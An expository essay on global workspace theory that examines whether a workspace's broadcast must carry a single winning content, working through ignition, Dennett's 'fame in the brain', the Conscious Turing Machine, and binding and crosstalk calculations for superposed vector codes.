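# Why a global broadcast might need one discrete winning content

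## What a global workspace is, and what "one content" can mean

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind made up of many specialised processes shares information among them. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and it has since become one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. Separate processes recognise faces, parse sentences and maintain balance at the same time, mostly without exchanging results. A small part of this information also reaches a common store or channel, the workspace, which sends it to all or most of the processes at once. This is called the broadcast, and a process that reads the broadcast and uses it is called a receiver.

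In the dominant version of the theory, the broadcast carries one content at a time. A content is whatever the broadcast state represents, such as "a red square on the left". Candidates compete, one wins, and the rest have to wait. This could be just a fact about human brains, or it could be something any workspace needs, because a broadcast that mixed several messages might be useless to its receivers. Whether a workspace needs a single winner is a question about information and control, and we can ask it without deciding whether a system with a workspace has experiences.

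### Competition, entry and broadcast

In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes someone trying to recall ancient Chinese philosophers. A memory process retrieves "Zhuangzi" without also retrieving German philosophers or dog breeds. The person isn't aware of this specialised search, but once the name has arrived, they can say it, type it, reason from it, picture the man or try to memorise him for an exam. Being in the workspace means being available to that many other processes.

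In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) divide the workspace's job into uptake (what gets in), broadcast (what goes out) and processing (what happens to a content while it is there). Contents compete for uptake because the specialised processes produce far more than the workspace can take. As they describe Baars's account, a candidate gains strength when several processes support it, but it stays in the workspace only if the receivers also send back signals in its favour.

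In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody knows in advance who will have to act. Each person then works out what it means for them. They trace the design to a speech recogniser that Allen Newell and colleagues built in the 1970s. Each part of the recogniser had incomplete evidence about a word, and the parts pooled their evidence on a common "blackboard" until one reading prevailed. The system could recognise nearly 1,000 words in ordinary noisy rooms, which was remarkable at the time.

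Baars's theory was psychological, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, later with the neurologist Lionel Naccache, turned it into a claim about brain circuits. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) describes specialised processors with mostly local connections, and a workspace of neurons whose long axons link distant parts of the cortex. Five kinds of processor exchange signals with this workspace: those for perception, movement, long-term memory, attention, and evaluating things as good or bad. Signals sent back down from the workspace can strengthen one processor's output and damp another's.

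Their computer simulation shows how the downward signals can help. In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word in ink of a different colour, say "blue" in green ink, and has to name the ink, although reading the word is the stronger habit. The simulated network had four units for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken names, with stronger connections to the names from words than from colours. It could read words, or name colours when there was no conflicting word, without help from the workspace. Then the researchers began to reward it for naming the ink despite a conflicting word. The network made a series of errors, and its workspace pattern kept changing for about 30 trials before settling on one that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word.

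In the neuronal version, a content enters the workspace by *ignition*. A stimulus sets off a wave of activity that travels up through the processors. If the wave is strong enough and lasts long enough, workspace neurons send back signals that boost the processors that started it, and these drive the workspace harder. This loop sustains itself and can outlast the stimulus. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, define ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while inhibition silences the others.

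Dehaene and Naccache (2001) illustrated the threshold with a toy network. A brief input passed through the whole chain of processors, including later stages that might deal with meaning or movement. But it produced only weak, brief activity in the workspace and never became available to the rest of the system. A slightly longer input pushed the workspace and processors together into lasting activity. Recordings that seem to show the same kind of jump in human brains are a large part of the case for the theory.

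### Four claims in one phrase

The 1998 paper contains a short passage in which Dehaene and his co-authors commit themselves to quite a lot. Only one workspace representation can be active at a time. It takes over in an all-or-none way. Once active, it can keep itself going and resist changes in the processors around it. If the broadcast also goes to every receiver alike, then "one content" covers four claims:

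- *singularity*: only one content is present at any moment;
- *discreteness*: a content is either in or out, with nothing in between;
- *stability*: a content that gets in stays for a while;
- *uniformity*: every receiver gets the same thing.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. A faint hum that fades slowly into a silent room lacks discreteness, because its presence is a matter of degree and it never arrives at any particular moment. Nothing competes with it, it lasts, and every listener gets the same hum. Singularity fails when two crisp memories, such as an old address and a friend's face, are both fully present for several seconds and available for any use. A slide show that runs too fast shows everybody one picture at a time, but no picture stays long enough for anyone to name it. A workspace that held a single cup, but sent only its colour to speech and only its position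 to the hand, would lack uniformity.

Uniformity requires only that the workspace send every receiver the same content. The receivers can respond to it differently, just as people who hear the same fire alarm do different things.

Different parts of the ignition mechanism account for these properties. The self-amplifying loop explains the sudden entry and the persistence, and long-range wiring explains the reach of the broadcast. Neither limits the workspace to one content, because two loops that did not inhibit each other could both ignite and last. Singularity also requires inhibition of all the workspace neurons outside the winning pattern. Even strong evidence of a sudden jump therefore supports discreteness without establishing how many contents the workspace holds at once.

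Writers on the theory also mean different things by "one". In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) says the theory predicts that only one mental object can be consciously processed at a time, while any other has to wait. Baars and colleagues describe a winner-take-all contest followed by a broadcast of roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds, but they put the capacity of a conscious moment at one to four unrelated items. In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, Zacks and Jablonka (2023) summarise the original theory in a sentence that calls conscious experience "singular" and also says it carries a small number of items. These statements are compatible only if a content is larger than an item, which leaves open how much larger.

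### Parts, strengths, blends and rivals

A single content can have parts, which removes some of the apparent conflict. In an example from Baars and colleagues, the sight of a coffee cup combines shape, colour, texture and reflected light, which different visual areas process separately. A coalition of all these areas wins the competition. A whole kitchen with the cup in it might win in the same way. No one who defends a single winner means that the workspace holds only one feature, such as colour.

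A single winner can also vary in strength. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research into a language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) allow that workspace contents vary in intensity and insist only that their presence is all-or-nothing. Both can be true if a content is either absent or present at some minimum level, and can then grow from there. As a stimulus slowly strengthens, the content should be absent at first, then appear abruptly at that minimum level, then grow stronger.

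A *blend* is a broadcast state that is a sum or weighted average of several contents. It is like a radio picking up two stations at once, while a weakly broadcast single content is like a radio playing one station quietly. Turning up the volume does not separate the two stations. Variation in a winner's strength is therefore not evidence against a single winner, but a blend would be, at least if it lasted and receivers used it.

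It also matters whether the contents in the mixture are *rivals*, meaning that they cannot both be true, or cannot both be acted on, at the same time. "That animal is a dog" and "that animal is a wolf" cannot both be true, and a person with one free hand cannot reach left and right at once. A red square on the left and the sound of a bell are not rivals. Baars and colleagues restrict their claim to rivals, writing that mutually exclusive broadcasts tend to degrade each other. Their example is binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows each eye a different picture and the viewer sees the pictures by turns. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add the impossible trident, a drawing whose prongs make sense at one end but not at the other. No single consistent object fits all the lines, so the viewer's reading of the drawing changes as the eye moves along it.

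Examples like these support requiring a workspace's contents to be consistent, but they don't by themselves show that the bell has to leave when the red square enters. A workspace that strictly bans contradictions could still hold six compatible contents. Some tasks even seem to require incompatible contents at the same time. A person comparing two incompatible plans needs some access to each, though switching quickly between them might be enough.

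### How to count contents

If a content can have parts, we can make the claim that the workspace holds a single content true by definition, by calling everything in the workspace one content. Two memories become "a pair of memories", and the square with the bell becomes "the current scene". No observation could then count against the claim, and we would learn nothing from it about minds or machines.

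In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined the J-space, a set of internal activity patterns that stand for words a language model is poised to say, and found that it could hold about 25 concepts at once. Dehaene and Naccache replied in their commentary that the real content is smaller, and is possibly best understood as "a single 'state of mind'". They have a decent reason, which is that many of the 25 are near-repeats or facets of one object. But the same phrase could be used to describe any number of unrelated concepts.

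A test of independence would prevent this. Parts count as separate contents if they can be changed, lost or used separately. The face can fade while the address stays, the house number can be corrected without changing the face, and a person can write down the address while the face reminds them of an old quarrel. The address and the face are therefore two contents, whatever we call the pair. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to be viewed sometimes from above and sometimes from below, fails the test. When the view flips, all the sides change apparent depth together. Because none changes on its own, the cube as seen is one content with many parts.

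The test gives a mixed answer for the coffee cup. Someone can name its colour and ignore its shape, which seems to be separate use, but when a ringing phone displaces the cup from the workspace, colour and shape are lost together. Mixed answers are probably common, so anyone who reports a number of contents should also report which question produced it. The test does settle some cases. If a person can lose one of the "unrelated items" of Baars and colleagues and keep the others, the items count as several contents, and their version of the theory has a winning coalition without singularity.

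### All-or-none entry and fame by degrees

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted much of the theory but disliked the picture of a place that contents enter. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, Dennett (2000) proposed "fame in the brain" instead, though he thought "clout" an even better word. On this view, a content stays where it arose and gains influence over other processes, without travelling to a special medium or appearing before an inner audience. Dennett gives the example of a novelist whose magazine cover and television interview are arranged when an earthquake takes over the news. The novelist has everything that normally leads to fame but is not famous, because fame consists in the effects that follow. By the same reasoning, Dennett found it incoherent to suppose that a content could be conscious for a few milliseconds with none of the usual consequences, so for him some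 persistence is part of the concept of consciousness.

According to Schwitzgebel, Dehaene holds that a representation either stops short of the workspace or goes out to all available receivers. Dennett instead holds that it can influence some receivers and not others, and that many processes compete, with no single workspace. Of the four claims, Dennett's view puts discreteness and uniformity in doubt.

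According to Schwitzgebel, the choice between them depends on how common partly famous contents are. A well-known possible example is a visual illusion that makes two objects of equal size look unequal. People say that one is smaller, but they open their fingers equally wide when reaching for either object, which suggests that accurate size information guides the hand but not the verbal report. A defender of ignition can reply that such cases are exceptions, or that specialised processes may pass information to each other without going through the workspace.

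Some evidence supports the second reply. In 2001 Dehaene and Naccache cited experiments in which people had to wait briefly after the objects disappeared before reaching for them. Their grip then began to follow the illusion. We would expect this if the accurate size information sat in a short-lived visual-motor pathway and only the workspace's version survived the delay. The evidence does not quite refute Dennett, who could say that briefly influencing one receiver is exactly what a little fame is. The two sides would then agree about how the hand behaves but still disagree about whether what guides it counts as a minor broadcast or no broadcast.

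The two views are also closer than their slogans suggest. Dennett presented his remarks as friendly amendments to Dehaene and Naccache, and he accepted that competition in the brain has thresholds with strikingly different outcomes on either side. In his account, the process with the most clout dominates until a stronger one displaces it. He added that some of the losing processes are also powerful, and that researchers can trace their influence even when the person cannot report them. A system could therefore have a clear winner at every moment and still lack a workspace that holds only the winner.

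### Contents as directions

We can describe strengths and blends more exactly using vectors, in both brains and artificial networks. Each unit in a network has some level of activity at any moment. Those levels, listed in a fixed order, form a vector that describes the state of the whole network. If there are only two units, we can treat their levels as distances east and north on a map and draw the vector as an arrow from the origin to that point. The same geometry applies to thousands of units, although nobody can draw the arrow.

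A content can then correspond to a direction, meaning certain proportions among the numbers. Suppose that in a network of three units, the levels 3, 0 and 1 stand for "dog". The levels 6, 0 and 2 have the same direction and twice the length, so they stand for the same content at greater strength. If 0, 3 and 1 stand for "wolf", adding them to the original "dog" levels gives 3, 3 and 2, a blend whose direction lies between the two.

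Dehaene uses this language for the brain, where the pattern of active workspace neurons, taken "as a vector", defines the conscious content. Gurnee and colleagues use it for language models, but they describe the model's state as a vector composed of simpler vectors for specific concepts, so one list of numbers carries many contents by design. In the neuronal model, inhibition among workspace neurons, rather than the vector format, restricts the workspace to a single content. The dispute is over whether a broadcast could work without that restriction.

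## The argument for a single winner, premise by premise

Most writers who describe a workspace with a single winner report the single winner as a fact about people, build it into the wiring of a model, or adopt it to keep the model simple. They do not argue that a workspace needs one, but some give part of a reason, and we can assemble an argument from these parts.

### Findings, wiring and a few reasons

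Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, builds a theory on the observation that conscious events always use up some limited capacity. Baars argues that the contents should be consistent with one another because mutually exclusive broadcasts degrade each other. But in 2013, Baars and colleagues wrote that the functional reason for the limited capacity still had no satisfactory explanation. They suggested that it might be a biological trade-off for global access, and compared the competing coalitions to radio channels competing for a narrow frequency band. A narrow band would explain why there is room for only a few messages, but not why there is room for exactly one or why evolution could not have widened the band.

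Newman and Baars (1993) propose that cooperating processors come to dominate the workspace and produce one "global message", which goes back out to all the other processors. They describe the system as highly serial, and say they took this and its other characteristics from basic findings about conscious processes, not from any particular computer architecture.

In the 1998 model of Dehaene and colleagues, inhibition among the workspace neurons produces the single winner. The specialised processors' connections are more local, so several representations can coexist there. The inhibition explains how the model produces a single winner, but not why a workspace would be worse off without one. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) similarly trace the bottleneck to long-distance connections, through which the first of two competing stimuli temporarily blocks high-level processing of the second.

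The 1998 paper does suggest a use for having one pattern follow another. The workspace acts as a "generator of diversity" that keeps proposing hypotheses and testing them on the world. A reason for testing them one at a time can be inferred from the simulation, although the researchers did not state it. After each answer the network received a single reward signal, positive or negative, and a negative signal weakened the connections among all the workspace units that were active together. If two hypotheses had been active during an error, the network would have weakened both, even if one was correct.

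Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021), in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, argue more directly that an organism must perform its actions one at a time to deal coherently with its environment, and that the workspace selects information and prevents interference. But this argument concerns output, and a system could hold several contents while performing one action.

The question was still open in August 2026. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) offers mathematical criteria for finding a workspace inside a network, but lists why access is serial and how one content suppresses another among the things its formulation does not explain. For a group of units, the method measures how well the rest of the network can drive the group, how well the group can affect the rest, and whether the same internal patterns are involved in both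 directions. Each independent pattern that can both be driven by the rest of the network and affect it is a "mode".

Kanai tested the method on an artificial network of 64 units, with a planted workspace of four units and a separate hub of four densely connected units that all behaved almost identically. The hub transmitted about four-fifths as much activity as the workspace, but it had effectively one mode, compared with 3.8 for the workspace. Its overall score was 0.67, compared with 3.24 for the workspace. Modes are patterns a group is able to transmit, and a group with several modes may still transmit only one at a time, so this result is not evidence against a single winner.

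### The Conscious Turing Machine

The Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, gives an unusually exact description of a workspace with one winner. It was inspired by Baars's theory and by Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) describes a version with about 17 million processors, each of which submits a *chunk* at every tick of a clock. A chunk contains the sender's address, the time, a short message, and a number. The number's size indicates how much importance the sender assigns to the message, and its sign indicates whether the news is good or bad.

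The chunks meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. After 24 rounds one chunk is left, and it enters a store that has room for only one. The store sends it to every processor on the next tick. The matches are partly random, and in the version the Blums analyse, a chunk's probability of winning the whole tournament is proportional to its score. Four chunks with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4, for example, would have chances of one in eight, one in eight, one in four and one in two. A chunk's starting place in the draw doesn't affect its chances. The Blums prefer this to always picking the highest score, which would shut out a chunk that scored only slightly less.

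The Blums broadcast one chunk because they want a simple model and "a single chunk will do". They add that it lets the machine focus its attention, but they don't argue that a machine with two chunks would fail. In their earlier paper, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), they say the broadcast ensures that the relevant processors all receive the same content at the same time. A store that held three chunks and sent them all to every processor would ensure that too. They also point out that a few chunks cycling through the store can imitate some aspects of a larger store. So the Blums chose one chunk for convenience, and their model is not evidence that a workspace needs this limit.

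The losing chunks still contribute to two totals that the winner collects as it moves up the tournament. One total adds up the importance of all the competing chunks, and the other adds up their good and bad values. Every processor can therefore work out the average mood of the competition. Each total combines millions of chunks, which would be a problem if the receivers had to recover the individual values, but they need only the total.

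### The argument in five premises

None of these works contains the complete argument. The version below is a reconstruction, which borrows from several of them and fills the gaps:

1. All receivers read one shared channel.
2. If the channel carries several contents at once, receivers cannot reliably recover any of them.
3. Even if they can, receivers that take up different contents act at cross purposes.
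4. A content must hold steady through several steps to be used, and a mixture does not hold steady.
5. No other arrangement avoids these costs as well.

Therefore the broadcast must settle on one stable content.

Premise 1 comes from the idea of a broadcast. Premise 2 goes well beyond Baars's remark about mutually exclusive broadcasts by applying it to contents of every kind, whether or not they compete.

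Premise 3 has a basis in Esser and colleagues' point about serial output and in Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote in 2001 that unconscious operations can run in parallel as long as they do not call on the same processors in contradictory ways. Contradictory contents can be harmless when nothing brings them together. Baars describes a puzzle in which a man on a mountain points at the sun at dawn, stays there all day, and points at it again at sunset. Asked where the two lines cross, most people say in the man, but the Earth has carried him to a new position and the lines cross in the sun. People use one picture in which the Earth turns and another in which the sun travels across the sky, and they make mistakes only when a question involves both. These pictures are stored beliefs, not broadcasts, but they suggest that premise 3 should apply only when conflicting contents feed into the same task.

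The first half of premise 4 also comes from Dehaene and Naccache, who held that activity must be amplified and maintained for long enough to become accessible to many other processes. They cited recordings from face-selective cells in monkeys. A face shown very briefly and then masked by another image produced a burst of firing that lasted about 50 milliseconds. Without the mask, the same brief presentation produced a burst of up to 350 milliseconds. The second half of premise 4 needs separate evidence, because these recordings compare an interrupted content with an uninterrupted one and don't show whether a mixture of two contents would last.

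Nobody in this literature defends premise 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A single winner has drawbacks too, because everything else has to wait. To show that a workspace must have one, we have to find a problem with broadcasting several contents and also compare a single winner with the alternatives, such as separate channels for separate groups of receivers, or labels that mark which part of the message each receiver should use.

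### Three independent reasons

The argument needs only one of premises 2, 3 and 4, provided that the remaining premises hold. Each of the three describes a different failure, which can be illustrated with a railway station. If two announcements come over the loudspeakers at once, nobody can make out either (premise 2). If two display boards are legible but give different platforms for the same train, half of a school party goes to platform 4 and the other half to platform 9 (premise 3). If one board shows everyone the same legible list of connections but keeps changing before anyone can copy it down, nobody can use it to plan a journey (premise 4).

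The premises also support different parts of the claim that the workspace holds one content. Premise 2 supports singularity, the claim that only one content is present at a time. It does not support discreteness, because a single content that fades in slowly may be faint but has no other content to mix with. It does not require stability either, since a channel could carry a different clear message at every moment. Even its support for singularity depends on how quickly the garbling gets worse as contents are added. If receivers can cope with four contents but not five, premise 2 supports a limit of four.

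Premise 3, that receivers should act on the same content, mainly supports uniformity. It supports singularity less directly, because several contents could be present as long as all the receivers followed the same rule for choosing among them. It also applies only to receivers whose actions have to fit together. When a person picks up a cup with both hands, both hands have to reach for the same cup, but the person's memory can store the sound of a bell at the same time without interfering.

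Premise 4 most directly supports stability. It could also support singularity and discreteness if the workspace behaves like a ball on a surface with several hollows, each standing for one content. The ball can't rest on the ridges between hollows, so it ends up in one hollow or another. Whether a workspace has to be built this way is a separate question. On a flat surface, the ball could rest anywhere, including halfway between two contents.

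So even if premise 2 were false, there could still be a good case for uniformity or stability. And premise 2 alone is not enough to establish all four claims.

### How strong a conclusion?

On the strongest reading of "must" in the conclusion, no workspace can work without a single winner, whatever its size, materials or code. This reading requires premise 5 to hold for every possible arrangement, so one working counterexample would refute it, such as an artificial network that broadcast several contents at once to receivers that used them successfully.

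A more modest conclusion is that a single winner is the better design under stated conditions. For example, the contents might be rivals, the receivers might control one body, or the channel might have few units for the number of things it has to represent. A counterexample would then have to meet those conditions and do as well as a single winner with comparable resources. This conclusion is harder to refute, but its defenders have to state the conditions. Otherwise, they could blame every failure of the single-winner design on the wrong conditions.

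The single winner may also be a side effect of how brains are built. Neurons with long connections and strong mutual inhibition may settle on one pattern whether or not this helps the receivers. Dehaene and Changeux's explanation of the bottleneck fits this reading well, as does some of the modelling that Mashour and colleagues review. They report that Joglekar and colleagues (2018) simulated the wiring of the macaque brain from a starting point largely independent of the workspace theory, and found that sudden ignition emerged from the reciprocal connections. If ignition comes with that kind of wiring, its presence in brains is weak evidence that a workspace needs it. But evolution can make use of a side effect, so this reading does not rule out that a single winner is also useful.

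Evidence that people have only one content in the workspace at a time would fit all three conclusions, so we couldn't use it to choose among them. The strongest conclusion would be weakened by evidence that people have several contents at once, provided that the contents were separate and the receivers used them. To tell whether the restriction to one content is a good design or a side effect, we need to know what happens to the receivers when it is relaxed.

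### What ignition is for

The three conclusions have different consequences for ignition. If no workspace could work without a single winner, every workspace would need a process that selects one, and the absence of such a process from an artificial system would be good evidence that it had no workspace. If a single winner is a better design only under certain conditions, its absence would matter only where those conditions held. If a single winner is a side effect of how brains work, ignition would be a reliable sign of a workspace in brains, but other systems could have a workspace without it.

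Defenders of the neuronal theory usually describe ignition in terms of what it does. Mashour and colleagues write that ignition amplifies and sustains a representation, which allows other processors to access it. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009) lists three conditions that visual information must meet to become conscious. Neurons in the visual areas must explicitly represent the features, their activity must reach a minimum strength and duration, and self-sustained ignition must occur.

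Amplifying and sustaining a content is different from excluding its rivals, however, and one could be essential while the other is a by-product. Kanai illustrates this with a simulation in which the amount a workspace transmits is its capacity multiplied by its *alignment*, the degree to which the patterns it can receive match those it can send. The simulated network had the capacity from the start, but while an internal gate was closed, its alignment was poor and it transmitted almost nothing. Transmission rose steeply when the gate opened. Kanai proposes that ignition in general may be a rapid change of this sort. If so, ignition has a real function, even though the simulation includes no competition between contents and no inhibition of losers.

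We therefore cannot argue that a workspace needs a single winner because it needs ignition. A better test would keep the amplification but remove the inhibition between contents. If the receivers did worse, the exclusion would be part of how the workspace functions, whereas if they did as well as before, it would only be a feature of how brains implement a workspace.

### Do all receivers read the channel in the same way?

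Premise 1 has a weak version, in which the workspace sends every receiver the same signal, and a strong version, in which every receiver also extracts the same content from it. The weak version is close to the definition of a broadcast. The argument often seems to rely on the strong version, because receivers with their own filters might be able to extract different contents from a mixed signal.

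The earlier example of dogs and wolves shows how. In it, "dog" was 3, 0 and 1, "wolf" was 0, 3 and 1, and the blend was 3, 3 and 2. A receiver connected only to the first unit gets 3 from the dog, 0 from the wolf and 3 from the blend, so the wolf makes no difference to it. Likewise, the dog makes no difference to a receiver connected only to the second unit, which can therefore pick out the wolf. But a receiver connected only to the third unit gets 2 from the blend and would also get 2 from a dog at double strength, so it cannot distinguish the two. Whether the same broadcast is garbled therefore depends on which units a receiver is connected to.

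The theory's models give receivers different connections to the workspace. In the Stroop simulation of Dehaene and colleagues, the winning pattern had opposite effects on the colour and word processors. In the Conscious Turing Machine, each processor must unpack a chunk's message if the chunk's importance exceeds that processor's own threshold. Baars pointed out in 1988 that specialised processors may use local codes and need to translate whatever reaches them. He compared them to a United Nations delegate from Fiji, who can listen to a speech in Chinese, Russian, French or English, none of which may be the delegate's own language. Translation does not require a filter that separates mixed messages, but the need for it shows that the theory's proponents did not expect receivers to be identical.

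Some information can also bypass the shared channel. When two processors in the Conscious Turing Machine win consecutive broadcasts, a direct link forms between them, and they can then exchange information without a broadcast. The Blums explain learning to ride a bicycle this way. At first nearly all the communication goes through the broadcast, and later most of it goes through the links, until the rider meets an obstacle.

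The Blums also give what may be the best reason for selecting centrally, in a footnote about why they do not link every processor to every other. They write that a processor with 17 million inputs might need its own competition to decide what to pay attention to. One central tournament does that work once for all the processors. The strength of this argument depends on how much computation the filters need. A fixed connection to one unit, like those in the example above, needs almost none, but a filter that has to find the most relevant item among millions may need a lot.

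Filters also have to be in place before the message arrives. This is easy when a receiver always needs the same kind of information. It is harder for the unexpected events that make a broadcast worth having, because nobody knows beforehand which receiver will need which content. Perhaps a receiver could use a cue about the current task to adjust its filter quickly, but then something would have to send the cue to the right receiver.

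The weak version of premise 1 therefore holds, but the strong version is false even for the models that have a single winner. This makes premise 2 harder to defend, because a defender must show that even receivers with suitable filters cannot read a mixture. It also makes premise 3 more important, because receivers can all read the broadcast correctly and still produce conflicting actions. If the receiver that controls speech extracts "dog" and the one that controls the legs extracts "wolf", the person may call the animal over while running away from it.

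## When adding contents together garbles them, and when it does not

Premise 2 is that if a channel carries several contents at once, its receivers cannot reliably recover any of them. The best-known reason to believe it is the "superposition catastrophe", a problem the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named in the 1980s. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a scene by switching on the unit for every feature in it. A red square beside a blue circle switches on all four units, but so does a blue square beside a red circle, so the two scenes cannot be told apart from the units alone.

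We can write this with vectors, listing the units in the order red, blue, square, circle. In one scene, the red square is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the blue circle is 0, 1, 0, 1, which add up to 1, 1, 1, 1. In the other, the blue square is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the red circle is 1, 0, 0, 1, which also add up to 1, 1, 1, 1. The two scenes produce the same signal, so no receiver can tell them apart. Spreading each feature over thousands of units would not help, because red + square + blue + circle comes to the same total whichever colour goes with the square.

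This result depends on a particular code, one that records which features are present but not which of them belong together. Premise 2 would be well supported if every way of adding contents had the same result, but the example doesn't show that.

### Keeping features together

Marking which features belong together is called *binding*. The most direct way is to give each combination its own unit. With units for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order, a scene with a red square and a blue circle is 1, 0, 0, 1, and a scene with a red circle and a blue square is 0, 1, 1, 0. We can therefore add the objects in each scene together and still tell the scenes apart.

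Networks can learn a remedy like this without anyone building it in. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once in the same set of units. The network developed units that responded to a single letter or to a single word, which is a combination of letters. The more words it had to hold at once, the more of these units it developed.

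The drawback of giving each combination of features its own unit is the number of units required. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten positions need 10,000 units this way, compared with 40 if each feature has its own. A receiver that only has to detect whether anything is red must also check 1,000 units, one for each combination that includes red.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more flexible method, which multiplies each feature by a *role* vector that marks what the feature belongs to. Let red be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1), and let the roles "colour of the square" and "colour of the circle" be (1, 1) and (1, −1). To bind a colour to a role, we multiply each number in the colour by each number in the role. In the first scene, red in the square's role gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and blue in the circle's role gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, −1). In the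 second scene, blue in the square's role gives (0, 0, 1, 1) and red in the circle's role gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which add up to (1, −1, 1, 1).

To find the square's colour, a receiver takes the first pair of numbers in the sum, multiplies each by the matching number in the square's role, adds the products and halves the result. It then does the same with the second pair. In the first scene, the first pair gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the answer is 1, 0, which is red. Applying the circle's role to the same four numbers gives 0, 1, which is blue. Each colour can be recovered without interference from the other because the two roles are at right angles.

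Smolensky's product of a 100-number feature and a 100-number role has 10,000 numbers. Other methods keep the length fixed. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses networks that store a whole sequence in one vector. Before adding each new item, the network transforms everything already in the vector with the same fixed matrix. An item that arrived three steps ago has been transformed three times. To read it, a receiver reverses the transformation three times and compares the result with the vector for each possible item. The number of times an item has been transformed serves as its role. However, the other items add noise to every reading.

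Each object also needs its own roles. If a scene contains a red square and a blue square, a role that means "colour of the square" receives both colours, and the superposition catastrophe returns. Position would work better as a role, since two objects rarely share one. Von der Malsburg's remedy used timing. In a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the units for red and square would fire together, and the units for blue and circle would fire together at a slightly different moment.

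A single winner also avoids the catastrophe, since a broadcast of the red square alone cannot mix up its colour with the circle's. But this works only if the winner is one object. Defenders of a single winner can let a whole scene win, and a kitchen with a red cup and a blue plate needs binding as much as two separate contents do. If the broadcast can keep the cup's features separate from the plate's, the catastrophe is no reason to exclude a second content.

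### How crosstalk grows with the number of contents

Binding removes the exact ambiguity but leaves crosstalk, the error that other contents on the channel cause when a receiver reads one of them. To work out its size in a simple case, suppose each content has its own random direction of length 1 in a channel of N units, and the broadcast is the sum of M of these directions. To check for a content, a receiver multiplies the broadcast by that content's direction, unit by unit, and adds up the products.

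A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1. Two different random directions give a number that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√N. The reading for a content that is present is therefore 1 plus M − 1 small random numbers, one from each of the other contents. Some of these numbers are positive and some are negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of how many there are. This noise has a standard deviation of about √((M − 1)/N). The reading for an absent content is just noise, with a standard deviation of about √(M/N).

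Suppose the broadcast carries 25 contents from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a receiver counts a content as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. The average results depend heavily on the size of the channel:

| Units (N) | Noise in the reading of an absent content | False detections | Present contents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | about 7,900 | about 4 of 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | about 39 | about 1 in every 64 broadcasts |
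| 10,000 | 0.05 | effectively none | effectively none |

With 100 units, the threshold is only one standard deviation above zero. About 16 per cent of random readings exceed it, or about 7,900 of the almost 50,000 absent contents. With 1,000 units the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and with 10,000 units it is ten.

Raising the receiver's threshold also reduces false detections, but it causes more misses. With 1,000 units and a threshold of 0.7, the receiver would make about 0.2 false detections per broadcast instead of 39, but it would miss an average of about 0.7 of the 25 real contents instead of almost none. The threshold matters less when a place is certain to be occupied, because the receiver can take the best match. Frady and colleagues distinguish this task from the harder one of also detecting whether the place is empty.

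With a threshold of 0.5, the channel needs about 67 units per content to keep the average number of false detections below one, or roughly 1,700 units for 25 contents. The number of units needed grows in proportion to the number of contents, so carrying just one content has no special status, provided that the channel has units to spare.

In a narrow channel of 100 units, however, one content causes practically no false detections, two cause about ten, and three cause about a hundred, so a single winner would be a big improvement. Premise 2 is therefore roughly true of a narrow channel with a large vocabulary and false of a wide one. Width here means the number of independent directions, which may be much smaller than the number of neurons. Neurons that always fire together add almost nothing to it, like the near-identical units in Kanai's densely connected hub.

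### Similar, strong and numerous contents

The calculation assumes that the contents are few compared with the number of units, and that they have equal strengths and independent directions. Real contents are often related. If the directions for "dog" and "wolf" overlap by 0.8, a broadcast of "dog" alone gives a reading of 0.8 for "wolf", well over the threshold. Selecting a single winner doesn't solve this problem, because it occurs even when only one content is broadcast.

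Related contents cause more errors when many of them share something. Suppose the 25 contents all concern cooking, and every pair of cooking words overlaps by 0.1. These overlaps all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. A cooking word that is absent gets a reading of about 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, and one that is present gets about 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the receiver would register every cooking word in the vocabulary as present. But the two readings still differ by 0.9, so a receiver that first subtracted what all cooking words have in common could distinguish present words from absent ones.

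The noise each content adds is proportional to the square of its strength, so one content at five times the usual strength adds as much noise as 25 ordinary ones. Amplifying one content can therefore make the others harder to read, even without any inhibition between them.

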